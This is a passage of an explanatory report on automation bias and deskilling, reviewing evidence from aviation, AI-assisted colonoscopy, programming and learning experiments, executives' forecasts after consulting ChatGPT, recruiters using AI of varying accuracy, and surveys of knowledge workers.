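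Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review traced both complacency and automation bias to attention. People with several things to do give less attention to whatever the machine is handling. They sometimes don't look at contradictory evidence, or look at it without taking it in. A record that someone opened a document is therefore poor evidence that they checked it.

The studies so far mostly compare people with and without automation, or with better and worse automation. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis to examine what happens as a machine takes over more of a task. With more automation, people's routine performance improved and their workload fell, but they understood the current situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what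 to do.

This suggests that an AI system that describes the state of a business is safer for an executive than one that also recommends a decision. The experiments only partly support this, because participants could usually still see the underlying information, and an executive may not be able to.

These percentages do not predict how people will behave in a cockpit or a boardroom. Many of the participants were students with a few hours' practice and nothing at stake, and the machines failed far more often than an autopilot does. More frequent failures ought to keep people alert, so the experiments may understate complacency about very reliable systems. But professionals have much stronger reasons to be careful than these students did.

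### Keeping pilots in practice

Airlines test and train pilots regularly rather than relying on them to notice that they are getting worse. In the United States captains must have a simulator check or training session about every six months, and European rules normally require a proficiency check as often. Since 2019 American airlines have also had to train pilots to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, has urged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. In its 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path, it asks airlines to set policies for this practice and to train pilots in monitoring.

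Practising a failure does not always prepare pilots to handle it. All three pilots on Air France 447 had practised losing their airspeed readings in a simulator during the airline's 2008–09 training season. But the exercise took place at low altitude, it did not include the string of messages that appeared on the real flight, and the pilots knew the failure was coming. BEA thought these differences helped explain why they did not connect what they saw on the flight with the procedure they had learned. Casner similarly found that pilots who said their airline had them practise puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults than pilots who said it did not, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

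After the crash, Air France added a simulator session with high-altitude flight, an approach to a stall and a landing without airspeed readings. BEA asked European regulators to require regular practice in stall recovery, including at high altitude, and to build surprise into training, which is hard to do in scheduled sessions. The French authorities ran about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which operated 350,000 flights, and BEA noted that crews generally knew how to behave while an inspector was watching. An organisation can pass every check and still know little about how its people would cope with something new.

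MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, describes the same difficulty in the armed forces, where a soldier may have to stay ready for a task that never comes up in their career. The usual answer is practice, but Casner and colleagues also suggested getting pilots to follow the automation more actively. They were unsure how well this could work, since people struggle to pay attention to a system that seldom fails. Handing the task back to the pilot from time to time may be more practical. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave participants a short period of manual control partway through a session, and the participants caught more of the automation's failures afterwards.

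In aviation this has also become a question of corporate liability. In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It found that they had made errors but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The Paris appeals court reversed that decision in May 2026 and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court faulted Air France over pilot training and thought the crew was not prepared enough for such a complex failure. The court held Airbus responsible for underestimating the sensor problem and failing to inform airlines properly. The presiding judge said the pilots "went as far as their abilities allowed".

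Each company received the maximum fine, which was only €225,000, and DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that both said they would appeal. The ruling is still striking because the court held the companies responsible rather than the pilots, and placed the duty to prepare the crew on the companies.

Regulators have also been reluctant to reduce the number of pilots monitoring the flight. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. Researchers commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

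### What the automation is worth

Flying became far safer during the decades when pilots handed more of it to machines. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell almost 40-fold, from one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Automation was not the only cause, since engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and training also improved. But autopilots don't get tired, and automatic warnings have prevented many collisions with mountains and other aircraft. Passengers are much better off, even if pilots are worse at navigating by beacon than their predecessors were.

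Automation can be worth having even when it deskills the crew, but the airline should still pay for practice. As an invented example, suppose that hand-flown aircraft would crash five times in ten million flights. With automation, there is one crash in normal operation over the same number of flights, and the autopilot disconnects unexpectedly on 1,000 flights. Well-practised crews lose one aircraft in those 1,000 disconnections, for a total of two crashes, while out-of-practice crews lose three, for a total of four. Practice therefore halves the number of crashes, but even with out-of-practice crews there are fewer crashes than there would be without automation.

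Dependence on a machine does not by itself show that people were wrong to adopt it. Going back to flying airliners by hand would be a mistake, and it could also be a mistake for a company to stop using AI because its managers were out of practice. Dependence is a stronger objection when an organisation is counting on its people to take over from the AI but has never tested whether they can.

Aviation is also a favourable case. An autopilot does a well-defined job, its failures are usually conspicuous, and independent investigators study the serious ones and publish their findings. Airlines make millions of comparable flights a year, so they can tell whether a change has made flying safer. A company that makes three acquisitions in a decade has too few to tell whether a change has improved its decisions.

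## Doctors working without AI after getting used to it

Casner and colleagues tested pilots only once, so they could not tell whether the pilots had ever performed better. Researchers who study colonoscopy can compare the same doctors before and after they start using AI, because each doctor does many similar examinations a year and records what they find.

In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. The main purpose is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Adenomas are easy to miss, and some doctors find many more than others. The usual measure of performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. But the rate also depends on how many of the patients have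 adenomas.

AI tools for colonoscopy analyse the camera picture as the doctor works and mark anything that looks like a growth. In 20 randomised trials, they raised the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points on average.

### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the centres used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations on the days without AI with those from the three months before the tool was installed. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

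Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69). The rate fell at all four centres. A comment published alongside the study, quoted in a press release on Scimex, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

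The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (eight, compared with six). If they were missing more growths, these were probably mainly smaller ones, though the numbers are too low to be sure.

### Did the doctors get worse?

Once the AI tool was in place, the trial used the date to decide which patients were examined with it, but it did not randomise patients between the months before and the months after the tool's introduction. In her critique *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers differences between these two groups of patients a major concern. She also points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

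Both the patients and the workload changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the three months after they introduced the AI, up from 795 in the three months before. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed.

The researchers could adjust only for what the records contained, and the records did not give the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients. That reason can greatly affect the detection rate. In a Norwegian trial described below, doctors found growths in 56% of patients having a check-up after earlier growths or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came because of symptoms. If ten in every hundred patients had moved from the first group to the second, the overall rate would have dropped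 by nearly three points, about half of the Polish decline.

The results from days when the AI was on also suggest that the patients had changed. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. If the tool worked as well as it had in trials and the patients were similar, the rate should have been well above 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking how each trial was run. A simpler explanation seems to be that the patients in early 2022 had fewer adenomas, which would account for at least part of the drop.

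The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose decline could easily be due to chance. There are too few doctors to conclude anything about differences between men and women, but a general effect of AI on human attention ought to have been more widespread. Rates tended to fall furthest at the centres where they started highest, and the researchers acknowledge that some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

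Even if AI did cause some of the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor who has done colonoscopies for 27 years is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is that doctors who come to rely on AI are less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI during a colonoscopy. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen might search less widely even when the AI is off. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and the doctor would need motivation rather than retraining.

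In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the study's findings more favourably, as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors practise spotting them less and may pay more attention to other things, such as exposing every part of the lining. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI off. In their reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials.

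### Studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the Norwegian trial, in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away completely. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, including growths other than adenomas. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

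| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after it stopped using AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any bad habits had time to fade.

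However, the experienced Norwegian doctors are a weak test of dependence because the AI had not helped them. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. The researchers think the experienced doctors may have been less enthusiastic about the AI, and doctors who took little notice of it would have had no reason to become dependent on it.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI, although three years is long enough for doctors to have improved for other reasons. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors in the study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI and 0.7% of those with it, and suggested that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and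 East* (2026) that the difference rested on only 47 cancers, which were mostly large, and that hidden differences between patients were the likelier cause.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. That study is too weak to show that experienced doctors lose a skill within months of getting AI, but it gives hospitals a good reason to check whether this is happening.

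### Skills that never form

All of the doctors in the Polish study had finished their training before the AI arrived. A doctor who learns colonoscopy with AI from the first week may never develop the skill that those doctors were at risk of losing, just as Amy at AccComp never had the ability that Sue had lost.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, calls this the difference between using existing skill and forming new skill. The same person can do both. A lawyer with 20 years' experience uses existing skill when she drafts a contract and forms new skill when she first learns to run a department. Data on how people use AI come mostly from skilled workers and do not record whether anyone is learning, so the data could look excellent even if the next generation were learning very little.

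There is little evidence on medical trainees. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will look for the AI's marks instead of learning to search. But a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found better results in later colonoscopies among those who had trained with AI.

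A randomised experiment with programmers shows more clearly how AI can interfere with learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half could ask for help from an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

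The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to supervise an AI that writes it. The programmers without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think that encountering and fixing them explains the gap.

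Some people learned well with AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants who had AI by how they used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
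| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so the benefit seems to come from thinking about the code, not from spending longer on it. But the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers.

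The experiment also lasted only about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards. Its assistant, based on GPT-4o, answered questions in a chat window, whereas current AI agents can do a whole programming job by themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because they leave people even less to do.

### Later experiments

Other experiments have also found that people can do better with AI while learning less. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), 55 students did three programming exercises with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the exercises (89% against 69%) but remembered less about them two days later (39% against 52%). *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found, in a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people, that people did better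 while they had AI, then did worse without it and gave up more readily. Fan reports that the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

However, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped people learn. 211 students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and were still 3.9 points ahead a week later. The students who mostly asked for explanations kept an advantage. The few who had AI write for them submitted much better essays that day, but when they wrote alone a week later, they did no better than students who had not been allowed AI.

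The instructions may help explain why this result differs from Shen and Tamkin's. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly according to how well they did. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone the same $150. A junior analyst with a valuation due the same day is more like the programmers, because the analyst also has to work fast.

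The effect also depends on how the tool is designed. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without it by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores. In another trial, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised empathic communication, which is closer to a manager's work than programming is. An AI commented on their own attempts, and they improved a great deal.

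Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is reducing skill development across a whole population. The experiments are too small and specific, and the large datasets do not measure learning. But the experimental results are fairly consistent in showing that people should avoid letting AI do the part of a task they are supposed to be learning.

### Who replaces today's leaders

Nearly everyone who now runs a large organisation learned to do so without AI. A finance director aged 55 built valuations by hand for years, and a superior found her mistakes. She may be a little out of practice, but she has those skills to fall back on. Her successor in 2040 may be an analyst today who has AI build the valuations, and who may never learn to do it by hand. Bainbridge foresaw the same problem for the second generation of plant operators.

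Testing today's leaders would therefore reveal little about the next generation. A company could test its senior people every year, find them all excellent at catching AI errors, and still have nobody able to replace them.

Professions that teach through apprenticeship are especially exposed to the loss of skills. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes how lawyers acquire judgement. A junior drafts a memorandum, a senior lawyer marks it up heavily and the junior revises it. If AI writes the draft, the senior lawyer corrects the AI's draft and the junior gets much less practice. When the senior lawyer retires, the firm also loses the person who could have taught the skill. Retraining someone who has lost a skill is easier than teaching it in a firm where nobody has it.

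Senior people may also learn more from using AI than junior people do. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, a trial registered by Autor, tested an AI tool for drafting and criticising patent claims. Contractor and Reyes report that senior lawyers who had used such a tool later did better work without it, while junior lawyers did not. This may be because the seniors knew enough to judge the AI's suggestions and learn from the good ones.

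Companies may find it hard to see which of their junior staff are learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who had used AI later did worse without it than their assisted scores suggested, while people who had not used it did better than their earlier scores suggested. A company that promotes people on the quality of their AI-assisted work could therefore pass over those who would be best at checking the AI.

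This matters little for skills a company no longer needs. Few finance directors can do long division quickly, and that doesn't hurt their companies. By 2040 AI may also be so reliable at valuations that human checking adds nothing. The succession problem arises when a company still relies on its leaders to catch the AI's mistakes but no longer gives anyone the practice needed to learn how. No experiment has followed people for the 10 or 20 years it takes to become a senior leader, so the size of the problem is unknown.

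Using AI in a way that preserves learning may take little extra time. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything, and scored 26 points higher on the quiz. The difference in time is probably greater now that an agent can finish such a task while the programmer does something else. A company could still have junior staff write their own analysis before they see the AI's, and have a senior colleague go through the differences with them. It would need to supervise this, because in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

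## Managers and executives who consulted AI

Managers' decisions seldom have a right answer that is known soon enough for researchers to score them, unlike the number of growths a doctor finds or a programmer's answers to a quiz on a software library. Experiments on managers therefore use narrower tasks, such as forecasting a share price or picking out good job applicants. Most of these experiments last a single sitting, so researchers learn more from them about automation bias and complacency than about deskilling.

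### An experiment with Nvidia's share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of Nvidia, a chipmaker whose shares had soared during the AI boom. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Participants looked at a chart of the recent price and privately forecast what it would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups of peers without AI, or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

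The two groups started with similar expectations. People who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. The researchers treated giving a price with decimals as a sign of overconfidence. This became more common after people consulted ChatGPT and less common after they talked to peers.

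The result on accuracy is weaker than it looks because everyone forecast the same share over the same month, so the researchers compared some 300 forecasts with a single outcome. The price presumably ended below most of the forecasts, and if so, anything that made people more optimistic would also have made them less accurate. Suppose both groups had started at an average of $140 and the price had ended at $130. The ChatGPT group's average would have risen to $145.11, further from the actual price, and the discussion group's would have fallen to $137.80, closer to it. If the price had instead ended at $150, the same shifts would have made the ChatGPT group more accurate and the discussion group less accurate. The researchers would have needed forecasts for more shares and more months to solve this problem, and even recruiting 3,000 executives would not have solved it.

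The shift in optimism is better evidence because it does not depend on what the price did later. But the experiment had no group that reconsidered without advice, and some people may change their forecast after seeing a steep chart a second time. The experiment therefore measures the gap between two kinds of advice, about $7.31, and cannot show how much of it came from ChatGPT raising forecasts and how much from peers restraining them. The people who used ChatGPT also worked alone, while the others worked together. A group that consulted ChatGPT and then discussed its answer would have separated the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of working alone. It would also have tested the researchers' recommendation to combine AI with human discussion.

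The measure of confidence has a similar weakness, because it would have counted someone who copied a precise figure from ChatGPT as overconfident even if they doubted it.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shift. ChatGPT may have assumed that the price would keep rising, and its detailed, confident answers may have impressed people. It also lacks the wariness that a person may feel when a price climbs so steeply. In a group, people don't want to look naive, which discourages extreme forecasts. The experiment did not test these explanations separately, but there is independent evidence for the first.

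### How language models forecast

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2025), Chen, Green and colleagues gave language models the past returns of individual shares and asked them to forecast the next ones. Short-term movements in individual shares tend to reverse, but the models forecast that they would continue. The forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and the ranges the models gave were too narrow. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), Green said that the models showed these biases even though they demonstrably knew the research on them. Changing the prompt only modestly reduced the models' extrapolation from past returns.

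An executive who asks ChatGPT about a share whose price is rising fast may therefore get an answer biased in the same direction as her own first guess. This makes ChatGPT a poor second opinion, because she would learn very little if it agreed with her.

People's own forecasts are also bad. An earlier version of the same paper, *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024), had GPT-4 forecast a single share's return over the next month in 9,959 cases. Its forecasts averaged a gain of 2.2%, or about 30% a year when compounded, which is far more than shares normally return. GPT-4 also gave a low and a high figure that should have contained the true return 80% of the time. These ranges were much better than those in earlier surveys of executives, whose 80% ranges had contained the actual return on the stock market only 36% of the time. The comparison is loose because the executives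 were forecasting the whole market rather than single shares. Still, an executive who had used GPT-4's range might have had a better idea of how wrong her forecast could be.

All of these results come from older models. The ChatGPT model in the Nvidia experiment had no live market data, so its answers could not reflect last week's earnings or a new export rule. An executive asking the same question in late 2026 can use a model that looks up the news and the latest accounts. None of these studies tested such a model, so they don't show whether current models still extrapolate too much. More information may not help much with forecasting one share's price over one month, which is nearly impossible for anyone. It could help a great deal with forecasting a company's own sales, because last month's orders are a good guide to next month's.

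### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people take less care when their AI is better. The participants were 181 professional recruiters, hired through a freelance platform at their normal hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each read 44 applications for a software job and decided which applicants to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so there was a right answer for every applicant.

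Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told them roughly how accurate their system was. They judged the first four applications unaided. For the next eight, they had the AI's recommendation and learned after each decision whether they had been right. They judged the last 32 with the AI but without feedback, and the main results come from these. Dell'Acqua dropped 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162 people and 5,184 decisions. The figures below are adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

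| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% system spent much less time on each application than recruiters with the 75% system, and followed the AI more often. Dell'Acqua describes this as falling asleep at the wheel. But recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long as those with no AI. Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 50% longer on each application than everyone else, perhaps because they were weighing a doubtful recommendation as well as the application itself. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the groups.

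The claim that better AI led to worse decisions is less well supported. The two groups differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance. The gap was clearer on a ten-point score that also took account of recruiters' confidence (7.37 with the weaker AI and 7.16 with the better one), but it was only borderline statistically significant. Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker AI's advantage mostly to experienced recruiters, who were more willing to depart from its advice. Departing from the advice hurt their performance when their AI was almost always right.

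In the experiment, recruiters with good AI made slightly better decisions than those without AI, but popular accounts have made the results sound more alarming than they were. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with good AI became lazy and less skilled, and made worse decisions than those with no AI. The experiment cannot show any loss of skill, because the whole job took about an hour and nobody tested the recruiters afterwards without AI.

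Collins also points out that Dell'Acqua varied how the AI was described as well as how accurate it was. The instructions said the better system performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one performed "well" and made "some". Those words may have affected the recruiters more than the difference between 85% and 75% accuracy did. If so, an employer might keep people alert by describing a good system more cautiously. Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the same difference in the recruiters' accuracy, but thinks it might find the difference in their time and effort.

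Dell'Acqua explains the loss of attention with a mathematical model in which people check a case only if the AI leaves them in enough doubt. Suppose that checking always gives a recruiter the right answer, but she finds it worth the effort only if it raises her chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. If the AI's answer about an applicant is 85% likely to be right, she checks, because checking adds 15 points. If a better AI's answer is 92% likely to be right, she accepts it, because checking would add only 8. The better AI has lowered the accuracy of the final decision from 100% to 92%, although she acted sensibly both times. Her employer may disagree that skipping the check was sensible, because it bears the cost of a wrong hire but doesn't have to do the checking.

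The model assumes that people are very accurate when they make an effort, though Dell'Acqua notes that the argument still holds if their checking is imperfect. In the experiment, however, recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, less often than even the weaker AI system.

### When deferring is rational

Collins argues that the recruiters with the better AI were too attentive. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time instead of 74%. The averages in the table imply that they overruled the AI on about 26 applications in every 100, and were wrong to do so on about 18 of them. Recruiters with the weaker AI overruled it more often, and were right to do so about half the time. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He notes that research comparing statistical with human prediction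 has also often found that a good algorithm improves a person's predictions, but that the two together still do worse than the algorithm alone.

A serious objection to the whole worry about dependence is that if an AI judges acquisitions better than a chief executive does, her shareholders should want her to follow it. Her declining ability to argue with it may then cost them nothing, and the surveys in which leaders said they trusted AI over themselves would be good news. Sensible people defer to doctors and engineers who have better judgment than they do, and an executive who overrules good advice to show that she is in charge does harm.

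But the recruiters had an unusually simple job, because Dell'Acqua told them to look only for mathematical ability. A company choosing a finance director has to decide how much it values caution, ambition or loyalty before any system can identify the best candidate. *Purpose Not Prediction*, a journal article on the role of managers, argues that their role lies in purpose rather than prediction, and that they would not necessarily become obsolete even if AI acquired social skills. AI can also help with goals, by showing what each would require giving up. Still, if two directors disagree about whether to close a profitable factory that pollutes a river, a more accurate forecast of its profits will not resolve their disagreement.

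The recruiters also knew only what the applications showed, whereas executives often know things that nobody has written down. A chief executive may have heard privately that a competitor's founder is ill, and an AI that has read only the accounts will value the competitor as if the founder were staying. If she deferred to the AI, she would be ignoring what she knew. She should probably tell the AI about the illness and ask again, but to do that she has to realise that the illness matters and that the AI does not have this information.

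A harder problem is knowing when the AI's answers are unreliable. Dell'Acqua told recruiters how often their system was right and let them test it on eight applications. Nobody gives an executive an accuracy rate for AI advice on acquisitions, and her company makes too few of them to calculate one. In the Nvidia experiment, for example, ChatGPT had no current market data and was answering a question that hardly anyone can answer, yet executives on average raised their forecasts after consulting it.

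In an invented example, a company faces 90 routine decisions and 10 unusual ones. The AI gets 98% of the routine decisions right but only half of the unusual ones, while the chief executive gets 80% of both kinds right. If the AI makes every decision, about 93 are right, compared with 80 if she makes them all. If she can recognise the unusual cases and decides only those, the total rises to about 96. But if she can't recognise them and takes over ten decisions at random, the total is about 92, slightly worse than leaving everything to the AI.

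In this example, her judgement is useful only if she also knows when to use it. If years of deferring reduced her accuracy on the unusual cases from 80% to 50%, she would no longer gain anything by deciding them herself. If the AI improved until it handled those cases as well as she did, she would have no advantage left to preserve. The case for deferring therefore gets stronger as AI improves, but its strength in a particular company depends on error rates that most companies have never measured.

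AI can also improve people's decisions without being better than they are at making them. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with AI made about six percentage points more correct decisions on average than those without, though most of that gain came from the nearly perfect system. The imperfect systems added two or three points. *Generative AI in Strategy Work and Firm Performance* (Vuori, 2025) provides some evidence from senior managers, using interviews and observed meetings to study teams that used AI in strategy work. Where team members shared a positive attitude to AI, they collaborated better on strategy and their firms performed better. Shared negative attitudes led to discord. Unlike either experiment, this study covers real companies making real plans. But successful teams may simply feel more positive about new tools, and this kind of study cannot distinguish that from a benefit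 of the AI.

### What workers report about their own thinking

Experiments with assigned tasks don't show how people choose to use AI at work. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week. The participants described 936 occasions when they had used it and said whether they had thought critically each time. The researchers explained critical thinking with examples such as checking the accuracy of code or the tone of an email. For each occasion, participants also rated their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to evaluate its output.

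Workers said they had thought critically on 59% of these occasions. The odds of reporting critical thinking were roughly halved for each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, and about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability. Workers usually felt that AI reduced their mental effort. They reported less effort on 79% of the occasions that involved understanding and organising ideas, and on 55% of those that involved judging quality.

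Eighty-three people said they relied on the AI because they trusted it for the task, and 55 said the task was too trivial to need much thought. Another 44 mentioned lack of time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Fifty-eight had trouble checking the AI's answers, for instance because they did not know the subject well enough. One person who used ChatGPT for marketing campaigns left the checking to another part of the team, which is reasonable if those colleagues know that nobody else is checking.

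A survey like this cannot show that confidence in AI makes people think less. Someone who asks AI to correct the grammar in an email has good reason to trust it and little need to think critically, while someone who asks it to find a legal precedent has less reason to trust it and more need for care. A mixture of such tasks would produce the correlation even if confidence had no effect on thinking. People who already dislike checking things might also convince themselves that the AI is trustworthy. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation, and recommend studies that follow people over time.

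The survey also relied on self-reports. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused making less effort overall with thinking less critically, especially when they liked the AI's answer. Nobody checked whether the participants who reported thinking critically caught more errors. The sample was young, with 72% under 35 and only seven aged 55 or over, so it probably included few senior leaders.

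In this survey, self-confidence was associated with more critical thinking. That may be reassuring about executives, since senior people tend to be sure of their own judgement. But the survey recorded how able people felt, and an executive who has not built a valuation for ten years may feel as able as ever even if the skill has faded.

### Time pressure and having to justify a decision

Dirk Lindebaum of the University of Bath and three colleagues have proposed a theory of how these habits might change managers over the years. Their paper, *A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI*, appeared online in the Academy of Management Review in August 2026. They use phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, to mean the judgement that managers develop by dealing with real situations and other people, and reflecting on what happened.

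In a summary published by the University of Bath, the researchers describe two paths. On the first, a manager under intense time pressure uses AI as a shortcut. She gets a usable answer, so she does not question the people involved, look for other views or investigate the situation herself. She solves the problem but learns little that would help with the next one. The researchers call the gradual result "epistemic de-skilling". Interviewed by Dunham (2026) in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*, Lindebaum gave the examples of a manager who turns to a chatbot instead of brainstorming with colleagues and one who asks AI to solve a problem instead of talking to the people who have it.

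On the second path, a manager knows that she will have to justify her decision. She uses the AI to challenge her assumptions and explore alternatives. When it cannot properly explain a recommendation, she has to work out the reasons herself, which develops her judgement. The researchers call this "epistemic up-skilling" and expect managers to find it harder than taking the shortcut.

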